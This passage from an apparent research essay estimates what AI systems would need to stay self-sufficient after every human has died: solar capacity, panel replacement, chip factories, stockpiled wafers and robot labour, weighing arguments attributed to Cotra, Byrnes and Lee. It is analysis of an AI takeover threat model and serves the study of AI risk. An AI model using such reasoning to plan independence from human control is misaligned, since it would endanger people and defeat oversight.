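Self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense, where AI systems keep going after every human has died, is a much harder test. The port site would need its own power, which if solar would take 5 to 8.5 GW of panels, plus batteries. If panels last 30 years, 170 to 280 MW of them would need replacing each year. That would take a panel factory supplied with glass, silver and purified silicon. Transformers need copper and a special grade of steel that only one American mill produces. Robots would have to replace the technicians at the site, in the chip factory and in all the industries that supply them.

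A smaller cluster would reduce the amount of each thing that AI systems would have to make, but they would still have to make almost as many different things. Running 100,000 copies of DeepSeek's model takes about 2% of the port's power and wafers, but a chip factory needs the same kinds of chemicals and spare parts whether it makes 30 wafers a month or 50,000.

Stockpiles are the best answer to that objection. At a 10% failure rate, twenty years of spare dies for those 100,000 copies would take about 1,250 logic wafers, which a large factory could make in less than a day. That would give AI systems two decades to learn to make their own chips, provided the panels, batteries and robots also lasted or had spares. Byrnes's argument depends on having that kind of time. Lee's doubt about unwritten factory know-how would still apply, because AI systems would eventually have to restart an industry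 that nobody had run for twenty years.
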